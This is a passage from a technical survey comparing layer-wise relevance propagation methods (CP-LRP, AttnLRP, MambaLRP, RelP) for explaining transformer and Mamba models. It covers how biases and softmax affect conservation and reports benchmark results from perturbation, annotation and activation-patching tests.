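The scores in every cell add up correctly. Only the extra neuron gives the inputs the same scores in each row, which makes sense because the inputs' contributions never change. When the bias is −2.9, equal division gives the second input a negative score even though that input raised the neuron's value.

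Achtibat and colleagues object to equal division mainly because it has the instability already described for Voita and colleagues' method, and can give relevance to inputs whose value is almost zero. Suppose such an input is a neuron whose value, 0.000001, is the sum of the contributions 1 and −0.999999. If it receives a relevance of 0.5, it would pass on 500,000 and −499,999.5. These still add up to 0.5, so a conservation check would not reveal the problem.

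Omitting the bias can reverse the signs of the scores, as the bottom row shows. Both inputs raised the neuron's value, but the bias pushed it below zero, so the inputs receive the negative relevance that belongs to the bias. A hidden ReLU neuron would be inactive here, but the linear layers that produce values in an attention head have no activation function, and their outputs are often negative.

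Omitting the bias from the denominator can also make the scores unstable. If a neuron's contributions are 2 and −1.99 and its bias is 1, its value is 1.01, which is large enough to divide by safely. Without the bias, the denominator is 0.01, and a relevance of 1.01 is split into 202 and about −201.

The extra neuron is the safest choice for an ordinary bias. It leaves a gap in the sum of the token scores, but the gap has a known size and cause. The other two options close the gap by assigning the inputs relevance that is due to the bias.

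### Models without biases

Biases can absorb relevance. Arras and colleagues note that LRP's token scores therefore add up to the logit only if all the model's biases are zero, and they use this to check their software. A user can set a trained model's biases to zero and see whether the scores add up to the new logit. The sum should match even if the model's predictions become useless. This check can catch a missing `detach()` in a normalisation layer, which comparing logits cannot.

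The zero-bias check tests the software but doesn't explain the original model's predictions. Some researchers have therefore trained models without biases. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) recommends this for exact conservation, along with rules that lose no relevance, such as the basic rule and the γ-rule.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and a version of ResNet-50, with and without biases. The result surprised them because earlier work had suggested that biases were important. They think the networks without biases learned to compensate by a kind of averaging within layers.

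Such compensation can defeat the purpose of removing the biases. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) describes image networks designed to be interpretable, in which all biases are zero so that the explanations are complete. The networks could still create an implicit bias from features present in every image, such as its edges. The relevance is then assigned to pixels and the sum is correct, but the edge pixels act as a constant and carry no information about what the image shows.

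The same work shows why one might want to remove biases anyway. In versions that kept a bias term, it sometimes accounted for most of the difference between the highest and second-highest predictions, as happened with two types of normalisation, BatchNorm and InstanceNorm. The size of the effect evidently depends on the architecture, since the bias term was not decisive with LayerNorm and even seemed to favour the second-highest prediction with PositionNorm.

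Many language models have almost no biases. The linear layers of the Llama models have none, and RMSNorm has no learned shift. According to the formula, the scores from a complete implementation of CP-LRP should add up to the logit for such a model, up to rounding error. BERT and GPT-2 have biases throughout, so their scores usually won't add up exactly.

A language model might still use a token that begins every input as an implicit bias, much as the image networks used edges. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, CP-LRP gave high relevance to the start-of-sequence marker in Llama 2-7b. Arras and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit did the same in Llama-3.2-1B. Neither group tested whether the marker acted as a constant, but its relevance would count toward the total either way.

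### The dispute over softmax

AttnLRP has another gap, which comes from the softmax function rather than from a bias parameter. AttnLRP sends half of an attention head's relevance to the attention weights, and this relevance must pass through softmax to reach the queries and keys. Softmax never outputs zero, and even if all N matching scores are zero, each attention weight is 1/N.

Achtibat and colleagues argue that this output of 1/N works like a bias and should absorb some of the relevance. They accept strict conservation for products and RMSNorm, which output zero when their inputs are zero. By contrast, they say, Ali and colleagues insist on strict conservation. CP-LRP avoids the problem by freezing the attention weights, so no relevance reaches the softmax.

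AttnLRP's rule follows from a Taylor expansion of the softmax at the actual input. If sᵢ is a matching score and aᵢ the resulting attention weight, the derivative of aⱼ with respect to sᵢ is aⱼ(δᵢⱼ − aᵢ), where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by sᵢ · R(aⱼ)/aⱼ and adding over j gives

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σⱼ R(aⱼ)).

The constant term of the expansion absorbs the rest.

The attention head from the previous section had matching scores of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0, attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and values of 2 and 4. AttnLRP assigned the two weights relevances of 0.75 and 0.5, a total of 1.25. The first matching score then receives

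1.10 · (0.75 − 0.75 · 1.25) ≈ −0.21,

and the second receives 0 because its value is zero. So 1.25 enters the softmax and −0.21 leaves it, and the constant absorbs 1.46.

The negative sign is correct. Raising the first matching score would shift attention from the token with value 4 to the token with value 2, which would lower the head's output. The rules that conserve the total all miss this:

| Rule for the softmax | First matching score | Second matching score | Sum |
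|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | −0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Identity rule | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Constant divided equally | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| Constant omitted | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The identity rule and equal division both give relevance to a matching score that is exactly zero, which makes the next step unstable. Omitting the constant avoids this, but it gives all the relevance, with a positive sign, to a score that had a negative effect.

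AttnLRP's stability comes with a large loss of relevance. The values in this head receive 1.25 and the matching scores −0.21, so only 1.04 of the original 2.5 units remain. Ordinary Gradient × Input would pass on 1.68. If all the matching scores are equal, or if nearly all the attention is on one token, the softmax passes on almost nothing and the head loses about half its relevance. Skip connections carry relevance around the head, so the model's total does not halve at every layer. Still, Arras and colleagues list AttnLRP among the methods that decompose the logit, which is true only if the softmax counts as having a bias.

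The argument from zero inputs is also weaker than it looks, because zero is not a special input for softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between matching scores, so two scores of 5 produce the same equal weights as two scores of 0. Adding 1 to both matching scores in the example leaves the attention weights and the head's output unchanged, but AttnLRP's scores become −0.39 and +0.19, though their sum is still −0.21. A bias in the key layer can cause such a shift, because it adds the same amount to all of a query's matching scores.

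The practical argument for AttnLRP's rule is stronger. In Achtibat and colleagues' Llama 2-7b example, the identity rule and equal division produced scores near 10¹⁵ and heatmaps that looked like random noise. The text was a Wikipedia passage about Mount Everest, and the model had to say how high an expedition climbed in 1922. AttnLRP highlighted the correct number most strongly, while CP-LRP also marked several irrelevant words. One passage cannot establish whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP is better, but it shows that forcing the softmax to conserve relevance can ruin an explanation.

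## Do conserving rules give better explanations in tests?

Researchers compare attribution methods over many examples, because one passage about Mount Everest isn't enough to tell whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP explains a model better. Some tests remove inputs and measure how the prediction changes. Others check whether the highest scores fall on evidence marked in advance. CP-LRP and AttnLRP almost always beat Gradient × Input, but which of the two does better depends on the model.

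### How perturbation tests work

Researchers use perturbation tests to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model relied on. The tester removes the input feature with the highest relevance, then the next highest, and so on, recording the output after each step. If the attribution is faithful, the output should drop quickly in this order and stay high for many steps when the tester starts with the lowest relevance instead.

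Take the review "a dull plot but superb acting" and its invented relevance scores, and suppose that the model simply adds up the contributions of the six words. Removing them one by one changes the logit as follows:

| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Least relevant first | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.37 |

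The gap between the two averages is 2.74. Achtibat and colleagues measure faithfulness by this gap, which is the area between the two curves. A random order scores about zero, and an exactly reversed order would score −2.74.

The main weakness of these tests, which worried Sundararajan and colleagues, is that the output may fall because the input is damaged and not because the model has lost its evidence. Measuring the gap between the two curves helps, since damage that lowers both equally cancels out. But it doesn't cancel if the two orders damage the input differently.

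The result also depends on what replaces the removed inputs. Ali and colleagues use the unknown-word token, while Achtibat and colleagues set the token's whole embedding vector to zero. Using zero may favour LRP, because LRP implicitly compares the input with a point near zero.

These tests depend only on the order of the scores, so they cannot detect whether the scores sum to the logit. A conserving rule can outperform other rules only by ranking the inputs better.

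Other perturbation metrics do use the size of the scores. Some remove part of every token in proportion to its score, so a method that gives many tokens high scores removes more of the text than a method that gives high scores to only a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that standard metrics can treat methods unfairly for this kind of reason, and it corrects for the amount of information each method is expected to remove.

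### CP-LRP on nine datasets

Ali and colleagues ran the first broad test of conserving rules for transformers. Seven of their nine datasets contain text: film reviews (IMDB and SST-2), tweets labelled for emotion, hate or sentiment, and lines of dialogue (Meld-S and Semaine). The other two contain graphs. Each node in an MNIST graph is a patch of a handwritten digit, and each BACE graph is a molecule that may or may not inhibit a particular enzyme.

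The tests use two tasks. The activation task starts with a text of "unknown" tokens and restores the original tokens, from highest relevance to lowest. Its score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. The pruning task removes tokens in order of absolute relevance, smallest first, and measures the squared change in the logits, so lower is better. For the film review, activation would restore "superb" first and "dull" last, while pruning would keep both words until the end because both matter to the prediction.

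The table gives the activation scores. "Attention × gradient" is a later method by Chefer and colleagues, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients and does not conserve relevance. The last three columns apply one or both of CP-LRP's rules to Gradient × Input.

| Dataset | Random | Attention × gradient | Gradient × Input | Attention rule | LayerNorm rule | Both (CP-LRP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
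| IMDB | .673 | .872 | .920 | .911 | .935 | .939 |
| SST-2 | .664 | .821 | .847 | .855 | .907 | .908 |
| Tweets, emotion | .516 | .675 | .652 | .675 | .735 | .750 |
| Tweets, hate | .640 | .762 | .772 | .797 | .829 | .838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | .484 | .611 | .651 | .668 | .710 | .713 |
| Meld-S | .460 | .548 | .591 | .594 | .632 | .635 |
| Semaine | .432 | .532 | .529 | .544 | .593 | .606 |
| MNIST | .324 | .426 | .942 | .942 | .947 | .948 |
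| BACE | .624 | .675 | .646 | .645 | .702 | .707 |

CP-LRP has the best score on all nine datasets in both the activation and pruning tasks. Its lead over Gradient × Input in activation ranges from .006 on MNIST to .098 on the emotion tweets. Gradient × Input is still far better than random on most datasets, so it captures some of what these classifiers rely on even though its scores don't sum to the model's output.

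Most of the improvement comes from the LayerNorm rule. On SST-2, the LayerNorm rule alone raises the score by .060, the attention rule alone by .008, and both together by .061. Mehri and colleagues also found that the LayerNorm rule mattered more than the attention rule in their image transformer.

The attention rule is unreliable by itself. It lowered the activation score on IMDB from .920 to .911 and made practically no difference on BACE and MNIST. In pruning, it made the result worse on three datasets:

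| Dataset (pruning, lower is better) | Gradient × Input | Attention rule | LayerNorm rule | Both (CP-LRP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.10 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| BACE | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Meld-S | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.48 |

However, adding the attention rule to the LayerNorm rule improves the result in all eighteen comparisons. Some of these gains are tiny, and Ali and colleagues give no margins of error, so the increase from .907 to .908 on SST-2 means nothing by itself. Chance is less likely to explain all eighteen improvements, although the activation and pruning tasks share the same models and explanations. On SST-2, the attention rule adds almost nothing to the LayerNorm rule in activation, but it accounts for about two fifths of the total gain in pruning.

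### AttnLRP on larger models

Achtibat and colleagues ran perturbation tests on much larger models. They used LLaMa 2-7b to classify IMDB reviews and to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, with 4,000 texts for each task. For images, they used the vision transformer ViT-B-16 on 3,200 pictures from ImageNet. The scores are areas between the two removal curves, so higher is better:

| Method | LLaMa 2, IMDB | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | ViT-B-16, ImageNet |
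|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| Attention × gradient | 1.61 | 9.79 | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | – | – | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP (γ-rule for images) | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |

Gradient × Input did fairly well on IMDB in the earlier tests but performs close to random on LLaMa 2. AttnLRP performs best in all three columns. Its advantage over CP-LRP on LLaMa 2 is many times the standard errors, which are about 0.05 for IMDB and 0.13 for Wikipedia.

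CP-LRP does less well here than in its original tests, where it beat attention × gradient on all nine datasets. Here, attention × gradient does better than CP-LRP on Wikipedia and slightly better than CP-LRP's ε-rule version on images. A method that conserves relevance at each layer evidently isn't guaranteed to produce a better ranking than one that doesn't try to.

About half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP on LLaMa 2 comes from its rule for the gated feed-forward blocks. Achtibat and colleagues started from CP-LRP and replaced its rules one component at a time. Changing the attention rules raised the IMDB score from 1.72 to 2.09, and then changing the feed-forward rule raised it to 2.50. On Wikipedia, the same two changes raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49 and then to 10.93.

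Achtibat and colleagues did not test CP-LRP with AttnLRP's equal split between the two branches of a gated block. Using that split might have closed part of the gap.

### The γ-rule on images

On ViT-B-16, changing the rule for linear layers mattered far more than changing the attention rules. Replacing the ε-rule with the γ-rule raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, while switching from CP-LRP with the γ-rule to AttnLRP added only 0.13. Ignoring biases, the γ-rule conserves relevance exactly and the ε-rule almost exactly, so the larger gain came from replacing one conserving rule with another.

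The results on two larger vision transformers were similar:

| Model | CP-LRP, ε-rule | CP-LRP, γ-rule | AttnLRP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 2.53 | 6.06 | 6.19 | 4.71 |
| ViT-L-16 | 4.96 | 6.97 | 7.17 | 4.35 |
| ViT-L-32 | 4.07 | 5.99 | 6.06 | 4.90 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model many times on partly hidden inputs. It beat CP-LRP with the ε-rule on two of the three models but scored far below the γ-rule versions on all three. On ViT-L-32, AttnLRP and the last version of CP-LRP differ by 0.07, with a standard error of 0.04 on each score, so they are effectively tied. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, when speed matters on such models.

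The γ-rule needs tuning, which complicates the comparison. Achtibat and colleagues used the perturbation test itself to search for the best combination of rules, and settled on γ = 0.25 for convolutional layers and 0.05 for other linear layers outside attention. They also tuned several competing methods, which makes the comparison fairer. But they warn that other models may need other values, so these settings may give worse results on a new model.

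AttnLRP may not be the best LRP method either. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers assign no relevance to positional encodings. It adds rules to assign it and reports better scores than AttnLRP on text and images.

### Matching the answer to a question

Tests against annotated evidence don't use damaged inputs. The tester decides in advance which tokens the model should rely on, then checks whether the attribution highlights them.

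Achtibat and colleagues used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short texts in which annotators have marked the answer. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly, then measured how often the token with the highest relevance belongs to the marked answer and how much all positively scored tokens overlap with it. The overlap is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either.

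| Method | Mixtral 8x7b: top token | Mixtral 8x7b: overlap | Flan-T5-XL: top token | Flan-T5-XL: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 56% | 0.35 | 60% | 0.39 |
| Attention × gradient | 91% | 0.40 | 94% | 0.53 |
| AtMan | 86% | 0.83 | 88% | 0.80 |
| CP-LRP | 50% | 0.40 | 91% | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 96% | 0.72 | 94% | 0.84 |

On Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP and CP-LRP perform almost equally well. On Mixtral, CP-LRP finds the answer only half the time, less often than Gradient × Input. Mixtral has gated feed-forward blocks and a router, which sends each token to a few of several "expert" blocks and weights their outputs with a softmax. Replacing CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's in attention raised its success rate from 50% to 70%. Replacing them in the gated blocks as well raised it to 78%, and doing so in the router too raised it to 96%.

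AttnLRP doesn't get the best score in every test. AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the attention layers and measures the effect on the output, has the best overlap on Mixtral. Attention × gradient usually ranks an answer token first but also gives positive scores to much of the surrounding text, so how well it does depends on the measure.

This kind of test can mislead because the annotation may not match what the model used. For example, Mixtral was asked which country Normandy is in. AttnLRP gave the highest relevance to "France", the marked answer, while CP-LRP gave it to "Normandy". The test counts CP-LRP's explanation as a failure, although a model could hardly answer the question without using the word "Normandy". Achtibat and colleagues concede that a model doesn't rely only on the marked answer, but they consider the test good enough to show a trend.

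### Finding the subject of a verb

The singular-or-plural test of Arras and colleagues leaves less room for disagreement. In "The paintings in the gallery are", for example, the evidence for "are" is "paintings". They collected about 29,000 such examples from real text, using a grammar parser to find each verb's subject. They then used the attribution methods to explain the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, using only the examples that the model got right.

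The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. "Gradient" scores each token by the size of its gradient alone. The version of CP-LRP used here includes the activation rule missing from the original experiments.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.0% | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
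| Gradient × Input | 29.2% | 21.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| CP-LRP | 68.8% | 56.0% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 64.1% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |

Both LRP methods beat Gradient × Input by a wide margin on all six models, but the rest of the ranking depends on the model family. AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama 3. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit leads, followed by CP-LRP and then AttnLRP. The GPT-2 result is some evidence against the idea that accounting for more of a prediction gives better explanations, because ALTI-Logit does not trace the feed-forward blocks' contributions back to the tokens.

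On the smaller BERT model, the plain gradient ties with AttnLRP but is slightly ahead in mean reciprocal rank (0.718 against 0.705), a measure that gives 1 if a subject token comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. On the larger BERT model, it trails AttnLRP on this measure but still beats CP-LRP. The gradient had a small advantage because Arras and colleagues tried two ways of measuring its size and reported the better one, but that can't explain its success on BERT or its near-random results on Llama 3.

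Which method does better can also depend on the measure. On GPT-2, CP-LRP places a slightly larger share of its positive relevance on the subject than ALTI-Logit (0.367 against 0.342 for the small model), but ALTI-Logit more often ranks the subject near the top. The share of positive relevance is arguably the more useful measure for someone who reads the scores as shares of the logit.

Arras and colleagues tried a fourth measure, which failed. It counts a token as correct if it is part of the subject and has positive relevance, or if it lies outside the subject and has zero or negative relevance. Gradient × Input scored best, at close to the 50% expected by chance, and the LRP methods scored below chance. The measure is flawed because words outside the subject can also support the right verb form, as the plural "these" does in "these paintings". The plain gradient scored only 4% on BERT because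 the relevance it assigns is never negative, so it is wrong about nearly every token outside the subject.

Errors in the annotation can matter as much as the choice of method. Ferrando and colleagues built a similar benchmark to test ALTI-Logit, but they marked the first subject in the sentence even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank was about 0.60 with their annotations and 0.81 in the corrected benchmark. The 0.21 difference is twice ALTI-Logit's lead over CP-LRP. The new annotations come from a parser and still contain some mistakes, but Arras and colleagues believe these don't noticeably affect the comparison between methods.

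Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking differs so much between model families with mostly similar components.

### Comparisons from 2026

The 2026 studies include newer models and less artificial tasks. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined mistakes that Qwen3 models made on ordinary benchmarks for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and long agent tasks. For each mistake, they identified the first wrong token and a better alternative, and explained the difference between the two tokens' logits. They then masked the most relevant input tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

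| Method | Average tokens masked | Mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |

In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style without commas, but the model wrote a comma. The gradient gave the highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both LRP methods highlighted "not allowed" and "commas", which is more useful for finding out why the model broke the instruction.

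The test covered only 60 mistakes, and the difference of 0.3 tokens between the LRP methods is too small to prefer one of them. Tan and colleagues agree that either method would work. They also found that AttnLRP's scores were slightly more concentrated on a few tokens, but a concentrated explanation can still be wrong. The test also had no random baseline, so it is hard to tell how easily masking any token would have changed the prediction. Tan and colleagues say that the small gap fits the original AttnLRP results, which is true for Flan-T5 and the image models but not for LLaMa 2 or Mixtral.

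Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, compared the methods on models that identify cell types. Two of these are language models, Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B, adapted to read a cell as a list of gene names. The third, scGPT, takes genes and their activity levels directly. The scores are again areas between removal curves:

| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
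|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| LRP with frozen attention weights | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |

Gradient × Input is worse than random on both language models, so its ranking of the genes is partly backwards. Integrated Gradients nearly matches LRP on Pythia but fails badly on scGPT. This is a poor result for a method that conserves relevance in theory, although LayerNorm makes Integrated Gradients hard to compute accurately.

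AttnLRP's attention rules do better on two of the models, while freezing the attention weights does better on Gemma 2. Like Llama, Gemma 2 has gated feed-forward blocks, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose a setup for it that freezes the attention weights and splits relevance equally between the two branches. So CP-LRP's rule of freezing attention weights is competitive on at least one model with gated blocks, once the gates have a suitable rule. In another model, which predicts how cells respond to changes in their genes, swapping the attention rules in one part of the network hardly changed the ranking of genes (rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.999).

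The same combination did less well in a test of internal components. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranked the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on 12 combinations of model and task. The test kept the top-ranked components, replaced the output of the others with values from a contrasting prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. Average scores above random were 1.05 for AttnLRP, 1.02 for Integrated Gradients with ten steps, 0.46 for the *RelP* method, which freezes the attention weights, and 0.19 for the equivalent of Gradient × Input. A method that learns its ranking by training on this kind of replacement scored higher than all four, at 1.79.

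### Results that hold across studies

The most consistent result is the advantage of conserving rules over Gradient × Input. CP-LRP beat Gradient × Input in all eighteen original comparisons, on all six models in the verb test (leaving out the failed measure) and on all three cell models. The one clear exception is CP-LRP's choice of top token on Mixtral, where it needed improvised rules for the gates and the router. AttnLRP has no such exception in these studies. The result holds for text, images, molecules and gene data, and for both perturbation and annotation tests, so a weakness in any one test is unlikely to explain it.

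The evidence that the LayerNorm rule is important also looks strong, though it comes from fewer experiments. The rule by itself improved all the original results, and Mehri and colleagues' test on image transformers also supports its importance.

Whether relevance should also pass through the attention weights depends on the model. AttnLRP does better by a large margin on LLaMa 2, Llama 3.2 and Mixtral and by less on BERT, while CP-LRP's attention rule does better on GPT-2 and in the one test on Gemma 2 tokens. The difference is small on Flan-T5, Qwen3 and the vision transformers. Part of AttnLRP's lead on the Llama and Mixtral models may come from how it treats gates and routers, which can be combined with frozen attention weights.

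The ranking of LRP against other methods is even less settled. ALTI-Logit scores best on GPT-2, the plain gradient roughly matches LRP on BERT, and attention × gradient beats CP-LRP on Wikipedia text. None of these comparisons includes a language model larger than Mixtral 8x7b, so it is unclear which method would do best on the much larger models now in use. For a new model, the safest course is to run the perturbation test with both attention rules and keep the better one, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did.

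## Does the principle work beyond attention layers and input tokens?

Ali and colleagues started from Gradient × Input, looked for the components that gained or lost relevance, and held the responsible quantities constant. This procedure does not require attention or input tokens. Nishankar and colleagues adapted it to hierarchical vision transformers. Other researchers have applied it to networks without attention and to neurons and features inside a model, and one group has used relevance to steer a model as it generates text.

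### Mamba, a network without attention

Mamba reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called the state. Its computing time grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a transformer's grows with the square of the length. At step t, the central part of a Mamba layer updates the state h and produces an output y:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜhₜ.

A determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, B determines how much of the new token it adds, and C determines what it reads out. Mamba computes all three from its input, so it can keep some information and drop the rest.

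Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, worked out what Gradient × Input does in each component and found three that break conservation:

| Component | What goes wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU activation, x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | The slope of σ adds an extra term, σ′(x) · x² · ∂f/∂y | Freeze σ(x) |
| State update | A, B and C depend on the input, so their gradients add extra terms | Freeze A, B and C |
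| Gate, which multiplies the state's output by another function of the same input | Relevance doubles | Give each factor half |

They also freeze the denominator in RMSNorm, as in CP-LRP.

Freezing the state update has the same drawback as freezing attention weights. Suppose the old state is 4, the new token x is 1, B is 1 and A is 1/(1 + x), so the new state is ½ · 4 + 1 = 3. With A frozen, the old state receives 2 and the token receives 1. Multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient gives the old state 2 and the token 0, so one unit of relevance is lost. Without the token, A would be 1 and the state would have stayed at 4. The token therefore lowered the state by 1, yet neither method gives it a negative score.

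Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured conservation by plotting the network's output against the sum of the scores, both for a Mamba model that classified film reviews and for an image version called Vim-S. Gradient × Input violated conservation severely, while the corrected method came much closer to the diagonal, where the two quantities are equal. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to biases, as Ali and colleagues did for transformers. The plots show an improvement, but its size is hard to judge without a conservation ratio.

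The corrected method also did best in perturbation tests on all the models and datasets. The table shows some of the results for the largest language model, Mamba-2.8B, and for Vim-S. Each score is the area between the two removal curves, so higher is better.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Medical biographies | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Images (Vim-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | −0.037 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
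| Gradient × Input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −0.018 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 1.217 |
| MambaAttr, an attention-based method | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 2.676 |
| LRP with only the normalisation rule | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 4.715 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the rules one at a time to see which ones mattered. They also tried freezing the gate instead of splitting its relevance. The film-review scores here are for a smaller model, Mamba-130M.

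| Version | Film reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate frozen instead of split | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without the state rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The state rule is by far the most important. The SiLU rule makes little difference, which agrees with what Mehri and colleagues found for activation functions in image transformers.

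Freezing the gate conserves relevance but, surprisingly, scored lower than letting relevance double. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer to split relevance equally between the gate and the state because this better preserves the direction of the gradient. Because the state carries information from far back in the text, they did not test freezing the state instead, which would send all the relevance through the gate.

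Adding only some of the corrections can also make the explanations worse. On images, LRP with only the normalisation rule scored 2.548, but a version that added the SiLU and gate rules without the state rule scored 0.144. That version also used the γ-rule in its convolution layers, but this can't explain the drop, since the γ-rule slightly improved the full method (from 4.684 to 4.715).

Relevance scores can reveal when a model gets the right answer from the wrong part of its input, which an accuracy test would miss. In one example, a Mamba model had to find a passkey, 6300, hidden in a long filler text. It produced the right number, but the relevance scores pointed to an unrelated sentence, "Pass the key to room 6300".

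### Estimating the effect of internal components

Researchers often use activation patching to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour. They run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. For example, the model should complete "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The second prompt swaps the names, so its answer is "John". If copying one attention head's output makes the model favour "John" on the first prompt, that head helps to identify the recipient.

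Activation patching measures the effect directly, but it needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n,

where n is the component's activation and L is the quantity of interest, here the difference between the logits of the two names. *RelP* replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP, defined so that n_original · ρ is the component's relevance. If `detach()` supplies the LRP rules, ρ is simply the gradient after those changes, so the method costs no more than attribution patching.

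The earlier RMSNorm example shows the difference. With the input (3, 4), the logit is 1.98, and replacing the 4 with 0 lowers it by 0.57. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 0.14. LRP, which freezes the denominator, predicts a fall of 1.13, which has the right sign but is about twice the actual size. The LRP estimate is still a linear approximation, because replacing the activation also changes the denominator.

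*RelP* compares both estimates with true activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one above. The table shows the correlations for attribution patching before the arrow and for the LRP version after it. The "main stream" is the sequence of vectors that the blocks add their outputs to.

| Model | Main stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
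| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

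The LRP version agrees better with true patching in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where both methods are accurate. The gains are largest for feed-forward outputs. Agreement is much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where a correlation of 0.62 leaves over 60% of the variation unexplained. The prompts also follow only three templates, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

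These results provide little evidence about conservation, which *RelP* assumes without reporting any relevance sums. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so estimates that were all double the true values could still have a correlation of 1 with them. The experiments also left out the rule that freezes attention weights, so the attention heads could still gain or lose relevance. Leaving it out may have helped the estimates match true patching, which includes a component's effect on where later heads attend.

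On GPT-2 and Pythia, only the rules for normalisation and activation functions differ from ordinary gradients. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate, so the activation rule may matter more here than in explanations of the input. Testing the two rules separately would settle this.

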